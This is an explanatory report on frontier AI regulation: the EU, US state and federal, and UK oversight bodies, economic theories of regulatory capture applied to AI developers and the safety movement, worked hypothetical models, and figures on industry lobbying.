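# Whose interests would AI safety regulators serve: developers or the AI safety movement?

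## Who regulates frontier AI, and what would it mean for a regulator to serve one side?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies, called developers, train them. Since 2023 governments have set up offices to test these systems, and the European Union and several American states have passed laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Developers try to influence the officials who write and apply such rules, and so does the AI safety movement, a loose collection of researchers, nonprofits, funders and campaigners who want rules against catastrophic risks from AI. Critics accuse each group of bending regulators to its own ends. Social scientists call this regulatory capture, which occurs when an interest group's influence on those who make or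 enforce the rules leads to a policy outcome against the public interest.

### The bodies

The bodies that oversee frontier AI differ most in whether developers may refuse to cooperate. Developers may not refuse in the European Union, where the EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. The Commission can fine developers, demand documents from them and evaluate their models.

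Some American states can also compel developers to act, though their powers are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state's Attorney General can sue developers that do not comply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's Department of Financial Services, will implement it (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Attorney General has a separate unit to lead her own office's enforcement of the Act (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*,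 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The duties that National Law Review lists are to disclose, report and register. None of them requires a developer to get the office's permission before releasing a model, so New York can fine a developer for failing to meet these duties but has no obvious way to block a release.

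In the United States, federal testing of frontier AI is voluntary for developers. The body responsible began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in the second half of 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its work as including voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards, and unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said in 2025 that the centre would be a place to check whether a model is safe, but "we're not going to regulate it".

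Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, evaluates the most advanced models and often gets access before launch, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* notes. No British statute requires developers to give it access to their models, so the institute too depends on their agreement.

Private evaluators are in a weaker position still. Among the best known is METR, a California nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of outside evaluation firms, but the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Late in 2026, OpenAI agreed to admit at least some embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter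 *AI #197*. Illinois will give private auditors a legal role from 2027, when its SB 315 starts to require independent audits of safety compliance.

Developers and campaigners can both have reason to influence a tester, even one without legal powers. A developer can show customers and legislators a test that finds no serious problems, while alarming results help campaigners.

### The two camps

Neither the developers nor the safety movement wants a single thing from these bodies.

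One important division among developers is between closed and open-weight companies. A closed developer keeps its model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, on its own servers and sells access. An open-weight developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, both closed, held the top five places on the capability index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58 points. The leading model from an open-weight developer, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, and its developer had not yet released the weights. The gap had been 3 points under the previous version of the index.

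If a rule required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, Anthropic or OpenAI could comply by shutting off access. A company that has published its weights cannot recall the copies, so for that company the rule would come close to a ban. Closed developers could therefore support a rule that would barely affect them but would restrict their open-weight competitors. Thresholds divide companies too. The heaviest duties in New York's Act begin at $500 million of annual revenue, so a firm just below that line has more reason to support the Act than a firm just above it.

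People in the safety movement disagree about how much to ask for. Some want transparency through published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which is roughly what California and New York have enacted. Encode, an advocacy group started by students, co-sponsored SB 53. Others, including the campaign group PauseAI, want developers to halt work on more capable systems. People in the movement also disagree about where to apply pressure. *AI #195* (2026), an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, carried an appeal to become a congressional staffer, a notice of a protest at Anthropic and an item on lawsuits to make the AI companies stop.

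An office that strictly enforced disclosure rules would please the first part of the movement and leave the second about as unhappy as before. So the claim that a regulator "serves the safety movement" is too vague to check unless someone specifies which part, and the same is true of "serves the industry". Developers and the safety movement also share some demands. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published his own proposals for AI legislation.

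### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through an identifiable mechanism, such as lobbying, job offers or control of information. By this definition, a regulator's blunder is not capture if no company was involved, and neither is a rule that benefits the public, even if it resulted from heavy company lobbying. Some industry influence is desirable, because companies know things about their systems that officials need to learn.

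The definition draws partly on Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, who with his colleague David Moss set a stricter standard of proof. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, hold that anyone who alleges capture ought to supply three things:

- a model of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it wrong
- a shift in policy away from that public interest and toward the special interest
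- action and intent by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

They also want the pattern to be consistent or repeated, so one bad decision would not be enough. They accept that this standard may miss real cases, but they think over-diagnosis is currently much more common.

The bar is high, and Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest to meeting it is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled entry into the airline business. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they were supposed to regulate. Even in the Board's case, Carpenter and Moss judge that proof of the airlines' own action and intent remains elusive.

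Most accusations of capture rest on much less evidence, typically just that a rule matches what some group wanted. In his own chapter in the volume, *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), Carpenter explains that such a match proves little because it can have other causes. Officials may be representing constituents who agree with the industry. They may have good reasons to give weight to some feature of the firms. Or the public's interest and the industry's may coincide on that point. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, argued that any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some.

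Their example of how the inference goes wrong is a federal limit on cotton dust in the workplace. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the limit once they had complied with it, and he inferred that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but the limit could also have survived because of inertia, because any change was hard to get past Congress and the president, or because the public liked it.

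The Associated Press reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. If Congress raises the centre's budget, OpenAI will have got what it wanted, but nobody could tell from that alone whether OpenAI caused the increase or whether the public lost by it. Accusers have interests too, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some talk of capture, particularly when companies make accusations that suit their own business.

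Capture can also mean too little regulation. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss describe a second form, which they call corrosive capture, in which organised firms make a rule or its enforcement weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. They cite two federal banking regulators that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, declared that federal law preempted (overrode) state mortgage laws for the banks they supervised. Most of the AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared weak rules or none, and only a few mentioned the use of regulation against competitors.

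Showing the corrosive form requires the same evidence. If the public interest requires binding rules on frontier AI, Lutnick's statement that his department would not regulate meets the first condition of Wei and colleagues. It leaves the second open, since an administration may dislike regulation without any prompting from industry. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and tasks it with guarding American technologies against burdensome foreign regulation. Staff who help developers in those ways are doing their job, so anyone who sees capture there has to look at the people who wrote CAISI's mandate and whoever influenced them.

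Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. They call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. The distinction matters for remedies because people who allege capture often demand abolition, which weak capture does not justify.

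### Can a group that seeks no profit capture a regulator?

Wei and colleagues wrote their definition for companies. Carpenter and Moss also concentrate on companies, which they think hold a special position in regulation. But they treat "regulated industry" as a convenient shorthand and say that other interests can capture a regulator too, including labour unions and activists who value some good, such as safety or the environment, more than the public at large does.

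There is a serious objection to calling safety advocates' influence over a regulator "capture". A company that captures its regulator gets higher prices, fewer competitors and cheaper compliance, which the public does not share, while a safety campaigner who wins a rule against engineered pandemics gets the same protection as everybody else. On this view, advocates can persuade officials of mistaken ideas, but this should not be called capture because the advocates get no special benefit.

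People can pull policy away from the public interest without making money from it. Every safety rule has drawbacks, such as slower medical research, more expensive software or a lead handed to a foreign competitor, and a group that cares intensely about one danger may accept more of them than most citizens would. James Madison's 1787 definition of a faction, which Carpenter and Moss cite, allows for this by including citizens united by a common "impulse of passion, or of interest". Advocates also have something to gain, though less than companies do, because a larger regulator means jobs, grants and standing for people with their expertise.

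The reply seems right but incomplete, because it needs to distinguish values from beliefs. If the movement wants stricter rules because it cares more about distant catastrophes than other people do, its priorities differ from the public's. If it wants them because it thinks a catastrophe is more likely than others do, and it is correct, it is asking for what the public would want with better information. An outsider who sees only the demand for stricter rules cannot tell which reason is behind it.

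The intent requirement is also hard to apply here. Carpenter and Moss require that the special interest knowingly push regulation away from the public interest. Read strictly, this would excuse anyone who believes they are serving the public, including sincere advocates and an executive who thinks that speed saves lives. A workable version would require only that the group meant to obtain the decision.

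### A test

With that adjustment, four questions are enough to examine any decision, whichever camp stands accused:

1. What did the group want?
2. What did the regulator do?
3. What would the regulator have done otherwise?
4. Who was worse off?

The first three establish influence. The fourth establishes whether the public paid for it.

In a hypothetical case, a state office can delay a new model for up to 180 days. A developer, Alder, has a model ready on 1 March and asks for no delay. An advocacy group asks for the full 180 days. The office orders a 60-day delay.

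The group wanted a delay of 180 days and the regulator imposed 60, which looks like a compromise. The regulator's files show that in January, before anyone outside had spoken to the office, its staff planned a delay of 20 days, the time their tests needed. They changed the figure to 60 after two meetings with the group, and nothing else had changed. The group's influence therefore accounts for about 40 days of the delay.

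Alder lost 40 days of sales, but a loss to Alder is not necessarily a loss to the public. Suppose each day without the model costs its users $5 million in lost benefits, or $200 million over the 40 days, and the feared accident would cost $100 billion. The public gains from the extra delay if it lowers the chance of that accident by more than 0.2 percentage points ($200 million divided by $100 billion). If the testers used the time to find and repair a dangerous flaw, the reduction could easily be that large, and the group would have influenced the regulator to the public's benefit. If the tests ended on day 20 and the model then sat idle, the extra delay did not reduce the risk, and the decision meets both conditions for capture by the advocates, though Carpenter and Moss would still want to see it happen more than once. A campaigner who believes the delay cut the risk by a full percentage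 point and an executive who believes it cut the risk by a hundredth of a point can agree on the first three answers and still disagree on the fourth.

The verdict would be different if the files showed a different history. If the staff had planned a 60-day delay from the start because the tests needed 60 days, then cut it to 20 after Alder's lobbyists called, the unfinished tests would be evidence of corrosive capture by the developer. If the staff had planned 60 days and kept to it, the group would have had no influence, however warmly it welcomed the decision.

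## What does the theory of regulation predict about who wins?

In the example of the 60-day delay, an advocacy group changed the office's plan in two meetings, and Alder, the developer, had no effect on it. Most theorists of regulation would have expected Alder to win. They built their models between 1965 and 1991 with airlines, railways and power companies in mind, but the factors in those models matter in AI too: how much each group stands to gain or lose, how easily its members can act together, and who has the information.

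### Small groups with large stakes

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $200 million each and would be worth $20 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $2 billion and the developers would lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But a developer with $200 million at stake will hire lobbyists, while a citizen with $20 at stake won't spend an evening reading the bill. She also gets her $20 whether or not she helps, so she has good reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding.

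Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses Olson's argument to predict that the largest technology companies will shape the rules that legislators write to constrain them. This prediction is part of his case that existing general law can handle most of the issues AI raises and that new statutes tend to entrench incumbents.

The AI safety movement claims to act for the dispersed public, but its own members are few and care intensely, so it doesn't fit neatly into either role in Olson's argument. If a handful of donors pay for the campaigners, the movement is more like an industry of five firms than like 100 million citizens. By Olson's argument, it would then have an advantage over the general public, like the industry.

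### What an industry would ask for

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), built on Olson's argument and asked what a well-organised industry would want from the state. He treated regulation as something an industry gets from a political party in exchange for votes and money or other help. The state can offer cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products or in favour of complementary ones, and price-fixing.

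Stigler expected that an industry would rather control entry to its market than receive cash, because newcomers would arrive to share any subsidy. His example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He thought half as much in cash would have pleased the industry equally, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. In his account, politicians go along with such schemes because an industry that loses a favour will fund a more obliging successor, and few voters will reward a politician for refusing the favour.

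This suggests that leading AI developers would want a licence that newcomers struggle to obtain, and restrictions on open-weight models, which are cheap substitutes for their own. Stigler also thought that some industries, such as domestic service, would have little use for regulation because nobody could police entry. Anyone can copy published model weights across a border, so restricting open weights might protect the leading developers less than they hoped.

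Stigler's evidence was thin. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which were starting to take freight from the railways. Stigler found that the limits were looser in states where farms had many trucks and where rail hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. These two factors and road quality accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits on four-wheel trucks. But following Carpenter, Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that long rail hauls may simply be a sign of a thinly populated state, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people. A legislature that cared only about the public could therefore have produced the same pattern.

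Some of the rules Stigler describes are harder to explain as serving the public. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

Stigler claimed in 1971 that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. Carrigan and Coglianese think the phrase exaggerates, and later events support them. Within about a decade, the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, two of Stigler's examples of control over entry. During the same period, environmental and consumer campaigners won extensive new rules that industry opposed.

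Stigler accepted that an industry never gets exactly what it wants, since small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. New York similarly favors small firms by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, though a legislator might choose the same threshold simply because the largest developers build the most dangerous systems.

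He also thought it pointless to preach to regulators. An agency serves whoever supports it politically, so reformers who want it to act differently have to change that support. If he was right, appointing a new head of CAISSI would make little difference unless the centre's political support changed as well.

### Politicians who balance

The economist Sam Peltzman revised Stigler's account in 1976. As Carrigan and Coglianese summarise his argument, a rational regulator wants support from every group that cares about the outcome, so it won't give the industry everything it wants. Each extra favour to the industry gains less support there and loses more elsewhere, and the regulator stops when another favour would lose as much support as it gained.

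For Alder's model, an official who followed Peltzman's logic might pick 60 days because a 61st would lose more support among developers than it gained among advocates. The official would consider how long the tests take only as far as voters cared about it. So a compromise between developers and advocates is not evidence that the public interest prevailed.

New York's law looks like what Peltzman would expect, since it burdens developers but gives the state no obvious way to block a release. A conscientious legislator might also write such a law when nobody knows enough to set technical limits.

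In 1983 the economist Gary Becker modelled the competition between pressure groups and included the effect of waste. If a policy costs one group $10 for every $1 it gives another, the losers have much more reason to fight it than the winners have to defend it. Wasteful favours should therefore be hard to keep. On this reasoning, a ban on open-weight models would meet strong resistance if it cost the businesses that build on them far more than it earned the developers of closed models, while a cheap safety test would meet less.

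The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that the kind of politics a policy produces depends on whether its benefits and its costs each fall on a few people or on many. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

| Who benefits | Who pays | Wilson's term | Example from AI | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Many | Client politics | A licence that keeps out new developers and raises prices for users | The industry |
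| Many | Few | Entrepreneurial politics | A duty on a handful of developers to report dangerous incidents | The industry, unless someone rouses the public |
| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | A rule that moves liability from developers to the businesses that adapt their models | Whichever side organises better |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A testing centre that taxpayers fund | Neither side, as general opinion decides |

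Most of the safety movement's demands belong to entrepreneurial politics. If Olson's argument were the whole story, such laws would rarely pass. Wilson argued that they sometimes do because a skilled advocate, often after a scandal or a disaster, makes a dispersed public care for long enough to get a vote. His explanation accounts for the environmental and consumer laws that Stigler's theory did not predict.

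The details of a rule can move it from one row to another. For example, a reporting duty that costs every developer the same large sum might drive out small firms. The biggest developers would then be its clients, regardless of what the campaigners who proposed it intended.

### Paying a regulator to keep quiet

Peltzman and Becker assumed that everyone involved knows the relevant facts. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988) drops that assumption. It models a monopoly, an agency that inspects it, and Congress, which sets the terms on which the monopoly operates. The monopoly knows whether its costs are low or high. If Congress doesn't know, a low-cost monopoly can pretend to have high costs and keep the difference.

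The agency sometimes discovers a firm's true costs and sometimes finds nothing. It can't forge evidence, but it can hide what it found, and Congress can't tell whether the agency hid something or found nothing. A low-cost firm therefore wants the agency to stay silent.

Suppose the agency's silence about damaging evidence is worth $60 million to the firm. Rewarding officials is inefficient, because a bribe may lead to prosecution, and a promised job or a friendly relationship may be worth less to the official than it costs the firm. If the firm must spend $1.50 to give the agency $1 of value, the most it can offer is worth $40 million to the agency. Congress can obtain the evidence by paying the agency that amount. Congress can also make silence less valuable to the firm by giving firms that report high costs a weaker incentive to cut them, which leaves a low-cost firm less to gain by pretending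 its costs are high.

In the model Congress does both, and nobody pays a bribe, but the public still pays for the agency's reward and gets a less efficient industry. So Laffont and Tirole think that visible collusion is probably only the "tip of the iceberg", and that the larger part is the rules and policies that exist to prevent it.

In AI, the hidden fact is more likely to be a danger than a cost. A tester who discovers that a model can help with cyberattacks could report it or claim to have found nothing serious. If Laffont and Tirole's reasoning carries over, legislators who cannot check the result should reward the tester for reporting dangers, or write rules that depend less on any single report. A duty that applies to every large developer whatever the tests show, such as publishing a safety plan, gives a developer less reason to try to influence the tester.

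Advocates can also benefit when a regulator withholds information. Laffont and Tirole extended their model to include environmentalists who suffer from the firm's pollution and want it to produce less. When the agency can prove that the firm's costs are high, Congress no longer worries that the firm is exaggerating them and lets it produce more. The environmentalists would therefore prefer that Congress never see the proof. The AI equivalent would be campaigners for a pause wanting a regulator to withhold a reassuring test result.

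To protect itself against the environmentalists, Congress narrows the gap between what the firm produces with the proof and without it, which as a side effect leaves a low-cost firm with more profit. Laffont and Tirole call the firm and the environmentalists "objective accomplices", because both gain when Congress is ignorant. They warn that the result depends heavily on the assumption that Congress cannot shut the firm down. Part of the AI safety movement wants that power over new AI models, so this result does not show that stronger campaigners would make developers richer.

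In the published version of the article, Laffont and Tirole (1991) also reach a more general conclusion that doesn't depend on that alliance, which is that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance than when it benefits from the truth. Consumers in the model have no influence, even if they organise, because they want the agency to disclose what it knows and Congress already pays it to do so. The distortions caused by opposing lobbies add up in the model, which casts doubt on the idea that such lobbies cancel each other out.

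### A contest with numbers

A simple model of a contest, with invented numbers, gives an idea of how stakes turn into influence. A legislature is deciding whether developers must pass a safety test before they release a model. Defeating the bill is worth $900 million to the developers, who act as one, and passing it is worth $100 million to the advocates, who do the same. The developers spend x and the advocates spend y, both in millions of dollars, and neither side gets its money back. The developers' chance of winning is

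x / (x + ay)

where a is the effectiveness of an advocate's dollar compared with a developer's.

The developers choose x to maximise their expected gain minus their spending, 900x/(x + ay) − x. They keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to the expected gain, which happens when

900ay / (x + ay)² = 1.

For the advocates, the same reasoning gives

100ax / (x + ay)² = 1.

Both left-hand sides equal 1, so 900y = 100x, and the developers spend nine times as much as the advocates, whatever the value of a.

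If a dollar is equally effective on either side, a = 1. Putting x = 9y into the developers' condition gives 900y/(10y)² = 9/y = 1, so the advocates spend 9 and the developers spend 81. The developers win with probability 81/90, or 90%.

If public alarm makes each advocate's dollar three times as effective, then a = 3 and the condition becomes 2,700y/(12y)² = 18.75/y = 1. The advocates spend 18.75, the developers spend 168.75, and the developers' chance of winning falls to 9/12, or 75%. Both sides spend about twice as much as before because the outcome is less certain, so an extra dollar is more likely to change it. The advocates would need a = 9 for an even chance.

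Developers do not act as a single group. Suppose some of them would gain $200 million from the test because their rivals would fail it, and the remaining opponents have $700 million at stake. If the first group pools its money with the advocates, the stakes are $700 million against $300 million, and with a = 1 the opponents' chance of winning drops from 90% to 70%.

Free-riding can have a similar effect without any defection. If three developers each have $300 million at stake and none will pay for the others' benefit, together they spend only as much as one such developer would alone. The developers then spend about $56 million against the advocates' $19 million and win 75% of the time. Free-riding hurts a dispersed public far more. If a thousand supporters each value the test at $100,000 and each acts alone, the developers win virtually every time. One donor who values the test at the full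 $100 million restores the advocates' 10% chance.

The advocates' stake is also hard to express in money. Someone who believes that the test could prevent a catastrophe may value it at $900 million or far more. If both sides valued the outcome at $900 million and could afford to act on it, each would spend $225 million and the odds would be even. If the advocates still valued the outcome at $900 million but had only $20 million, they would spend all of it, the developers would spend about $114 million, and the developers would win about 85% of the time.

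None of these figures depends on whether the test is a good idea.

### Is AI unusually prone to capture?

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Metcalf argues for caution because AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. According to the abstract, as reproduced on Longterm Wiki, capture here means that powerful organisations use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. There are three reasons to expect this in AI: the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

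The speed of change seems to be the weakest of these reasons. Rapid progress does make officials depend on companies to understand the newest systems. But the agencies that best fit Stigler's theory had decades to develop their habits. The Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had not allowed a single new trunk airline by the time he wrote. A favourable rule is worth most to a company that expects to benefit from it for years, so a developer whose product may be obsolete in eighteen months has less reason to seek one. However, if legislators and agencies find rules hard to revise, as Dickinson fears, a rule built around today's leading systems could protect their makers even after better alternatives appear.

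Unequal information is a stronger reason. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists gaps in expertise, the revolving door (staff moving between regulators and companies) and control of the agenda as ways AI rules are captured without corruption. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, also says that regulators find it hard not to defer to firms' expertise.

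Laffont and Tirole's model suggests that this argument treats two problems as one. If a developer knows more than the regulator, it can mislead the regulator and doesn't need to influence it. If the regulator knows more than the legislature, the developer has a reason to buy the regulator's silence. Nobody needs to capture a regulator that learns nothing, though such a regulator is also useless to the public. Better-equipped testers would reduce the developer's advantage over the regulator, but they would also give the developer reason to buy silence more often, unless legislators or the public could see the results.

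Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that a concentrated market with many uses would create high financial stakes, which could increase lobbying beyond its already substantial level. Stigler also suggested that a more concentrated industry could put more resources into a campaign for legislation, though he called this only a plausible conjecture.

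Free-riding is less of a problem when there are few firms, and in the contest above a single developer with $900 million at stake did better than three with $300 million each. But this advantage disappears if the firms want different rules. A closed developer and an open-weight developer may have as much reason to lobby against each other as against the safety movement. Stigler also thought larger industries arouse more opposition, because their demands cost other people more.

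So Metcalf has good grounds for expecting attempts at capture. Finding out whether AI is more prone to capture than industries such as drugs or banking would require comparing them, since drug and bank regulators also face powerful companies that know more than they do. Metcalf's definition of capture is also narrow. It covers groups that enrich themselves, so it would miss most of what people fear from the safety movement. Stigler's definition was broader, since he allowed that an industry or any "other group of like-minded people" might use the state for its own purposes.

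### Strict rules or weak ones?

Stigler's theory suggests that leading developers will want strict rules if the burden falls mainly on other companies. A licence that costs $100 million a year takes 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and two-thirds of the revenue of a company that earns $150 million. The larger company might welcome the licence, but it would fight a rule that kept only the most capable models off the market for six months, because it would lose the most. Advocates who sincerely want a licence may end up giving moral cover to the firms that profit from it. R Street, a free-market think tank, sees AI safety advocates this way and calls them the "Baptists" in a familiar theory of capture.

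In Laffont and Tirole's model, by contrast, a firm has no rivals to exclude and wants the legislature to stay ignorant. A developer in that position would resist inspections and disclosure most. Wei and colleagues found that experts feared weak rules, which fits this model better than Stigler's theory. The experts also worried that rules would over-emphasise some policy goals at the expense of others, a problem separate from how strict the rules are.

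Companies may not need new rules to benefit from regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that large technology firms have often turned existing regulation to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers against competitors.

A rule can also be strict for one firm and lenient for another. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. It finds that badly designed minimum requirements can lower overall safety, because the developer does less safety work and relies on what the law requires of the second company. A developer might therefore sincerely campaign for tough standards and still prefer that its customers bear the cost. The paper also finds that better-designed rules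 can improve safety and leave both companies better off.

A good way to test Stigler's theory would be to compare different developers' support for a particular rule. If he is right, developers will back rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves and oppose rules that do the reverse. If leading developers regularly opposed rules that favoured them over their rivals, that would count against his theory, at least for AI.

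### What happens when public attention fades?

The models also disagree about how long the safety movement could keep any influence it gains. In the contest model, when public alarm ends, *a* falls from 3 back to 1 and the developers' chance of winning rises from 75% to 90%. Olson and Wilson also suggest that the movement's influence would fade. Voters who noticed AI because of a scandal will turn to something else, while developers will stay interested because the rules cost them money every year. The law may remain in force, but developers will face less competition for influence over how the regulator enforces it.

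This argument is more persuasive about the public than about the movement. An organisation with permanent staff and a committed donor can still attend a meeting about reporting forms three years after the last scandal. Laffont and Tirole treat a group's influence as depending on what it costs the group to organise and to benefit the agency. Public awareness lowers that cost, but so does government funding for groups that take part in an agency's proceedings, and such funding can continue after news coverage fades. The regulatory scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a formal seat for public interest groups, which might have the same effect.

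The movement's share of influence could even grow when few people are paying attention. Developers and professional advocates may then be the only ones involved, and they may agree on something that suits them both. The general public could lose out whichever group gained more.

To find out which account is right, a researcher would need to follow the same regulator through years of heavy and light news coverage. If the movement's influence depends on public alarm, enforcement should soften as coverage falls, even when the advocates' budgets hold steady. If it depends on organisation, cutting those budgets should weaken enforcement more than a drop in coverage does.

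## How do developers use lobbying, campaign money and draft laws?

Economic models can explain why a developer would want to influence a regulator, but not how developers do it. Much of the activity is private, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI policy about what they had seen companies do.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

The study consists of 17 interviews from January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The researchers found interviewees through their employers, published lists of experts, web searches and referrals from people they knew. They looked for a range of political outlooks but approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose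 AI.

Interviewees looked at a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials toward some problems and remedies and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials privately, appear at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research with funding and computing power | 10 |
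| Information management | Withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund campaigns, offer speaking engagements | 4 |
| Information overload | Swamp officials with material | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall the bodies that write standards | 1 |

Agenda-setting included telling officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China. Interviewees also worried that companies' voluntary safety policies would become the starting point for legislation. Anthropic published such a policy in 2023, and California now requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. The resemblance doesn't prove that company policies shaped the law, and Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can be beneficial. But a law that copies what a company already does adds little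 to that company's costs. The former congressional staffer thought large companies might want such a law, since it would spare them further investment and force competitors up to their level.

Most interviewees feared weak rules, including exemptions for particular companies and laws that moved duties from developers to the businesses that use their models. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to gain an advantage over competitors, and two doubted that it mattered. One said developers had not yet turned their products into a successful business, so they had no market to protect. The other said a regulatory barrier is irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

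Most also thought that American policy had not been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about what counts as capture.

The counts show in how many interviews a channel came up as important, not how much companies achieved through it. The researchers asked only about industry, so the study can't show whether safety advocates used the same channels.

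Three of the findings are now dated. Donations came up as important in only four interviews, but in 2026 two networks of political committees spent more than $110 million on the congressional elections. Developers now have a market to protect, and by September 2026 investors expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to list their shares. Finally, in 2024 no interviewee thought companies were trying to change which part of government regulates AI. Wei and colleagues count weak federal rules that override state rules as an example of this kind of capture, and whether to override state rules has since become one of the main disputes between the industry's political committees and their opponents.

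### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. The 2026 figures below for Meta come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and those for Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Earlier figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

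| Company | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.0 million | $2.11 million |

OpenAI reported spending $1.53 million on lobbying in the same quarter of 2026. In the second quarter of 2025, its for-profit company spent $620,000 and its nonprofit arm $150,000, according to Axios (2025), so OpenAI's total roughly doubled in five quarters. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

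*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, so the growth rate is probably more informative than the total.

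Meta spends more than Anthropic partly because it also lobbies on other issues, such as privacy, online safety and digital taxes. Lobbying firms' income from AI work is a better measure of lobbying on AI itself. That income was almost $130 million in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Issue One (2026), another watchdog, counted 324 lobbyists working for six large technology and AI companies in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress.

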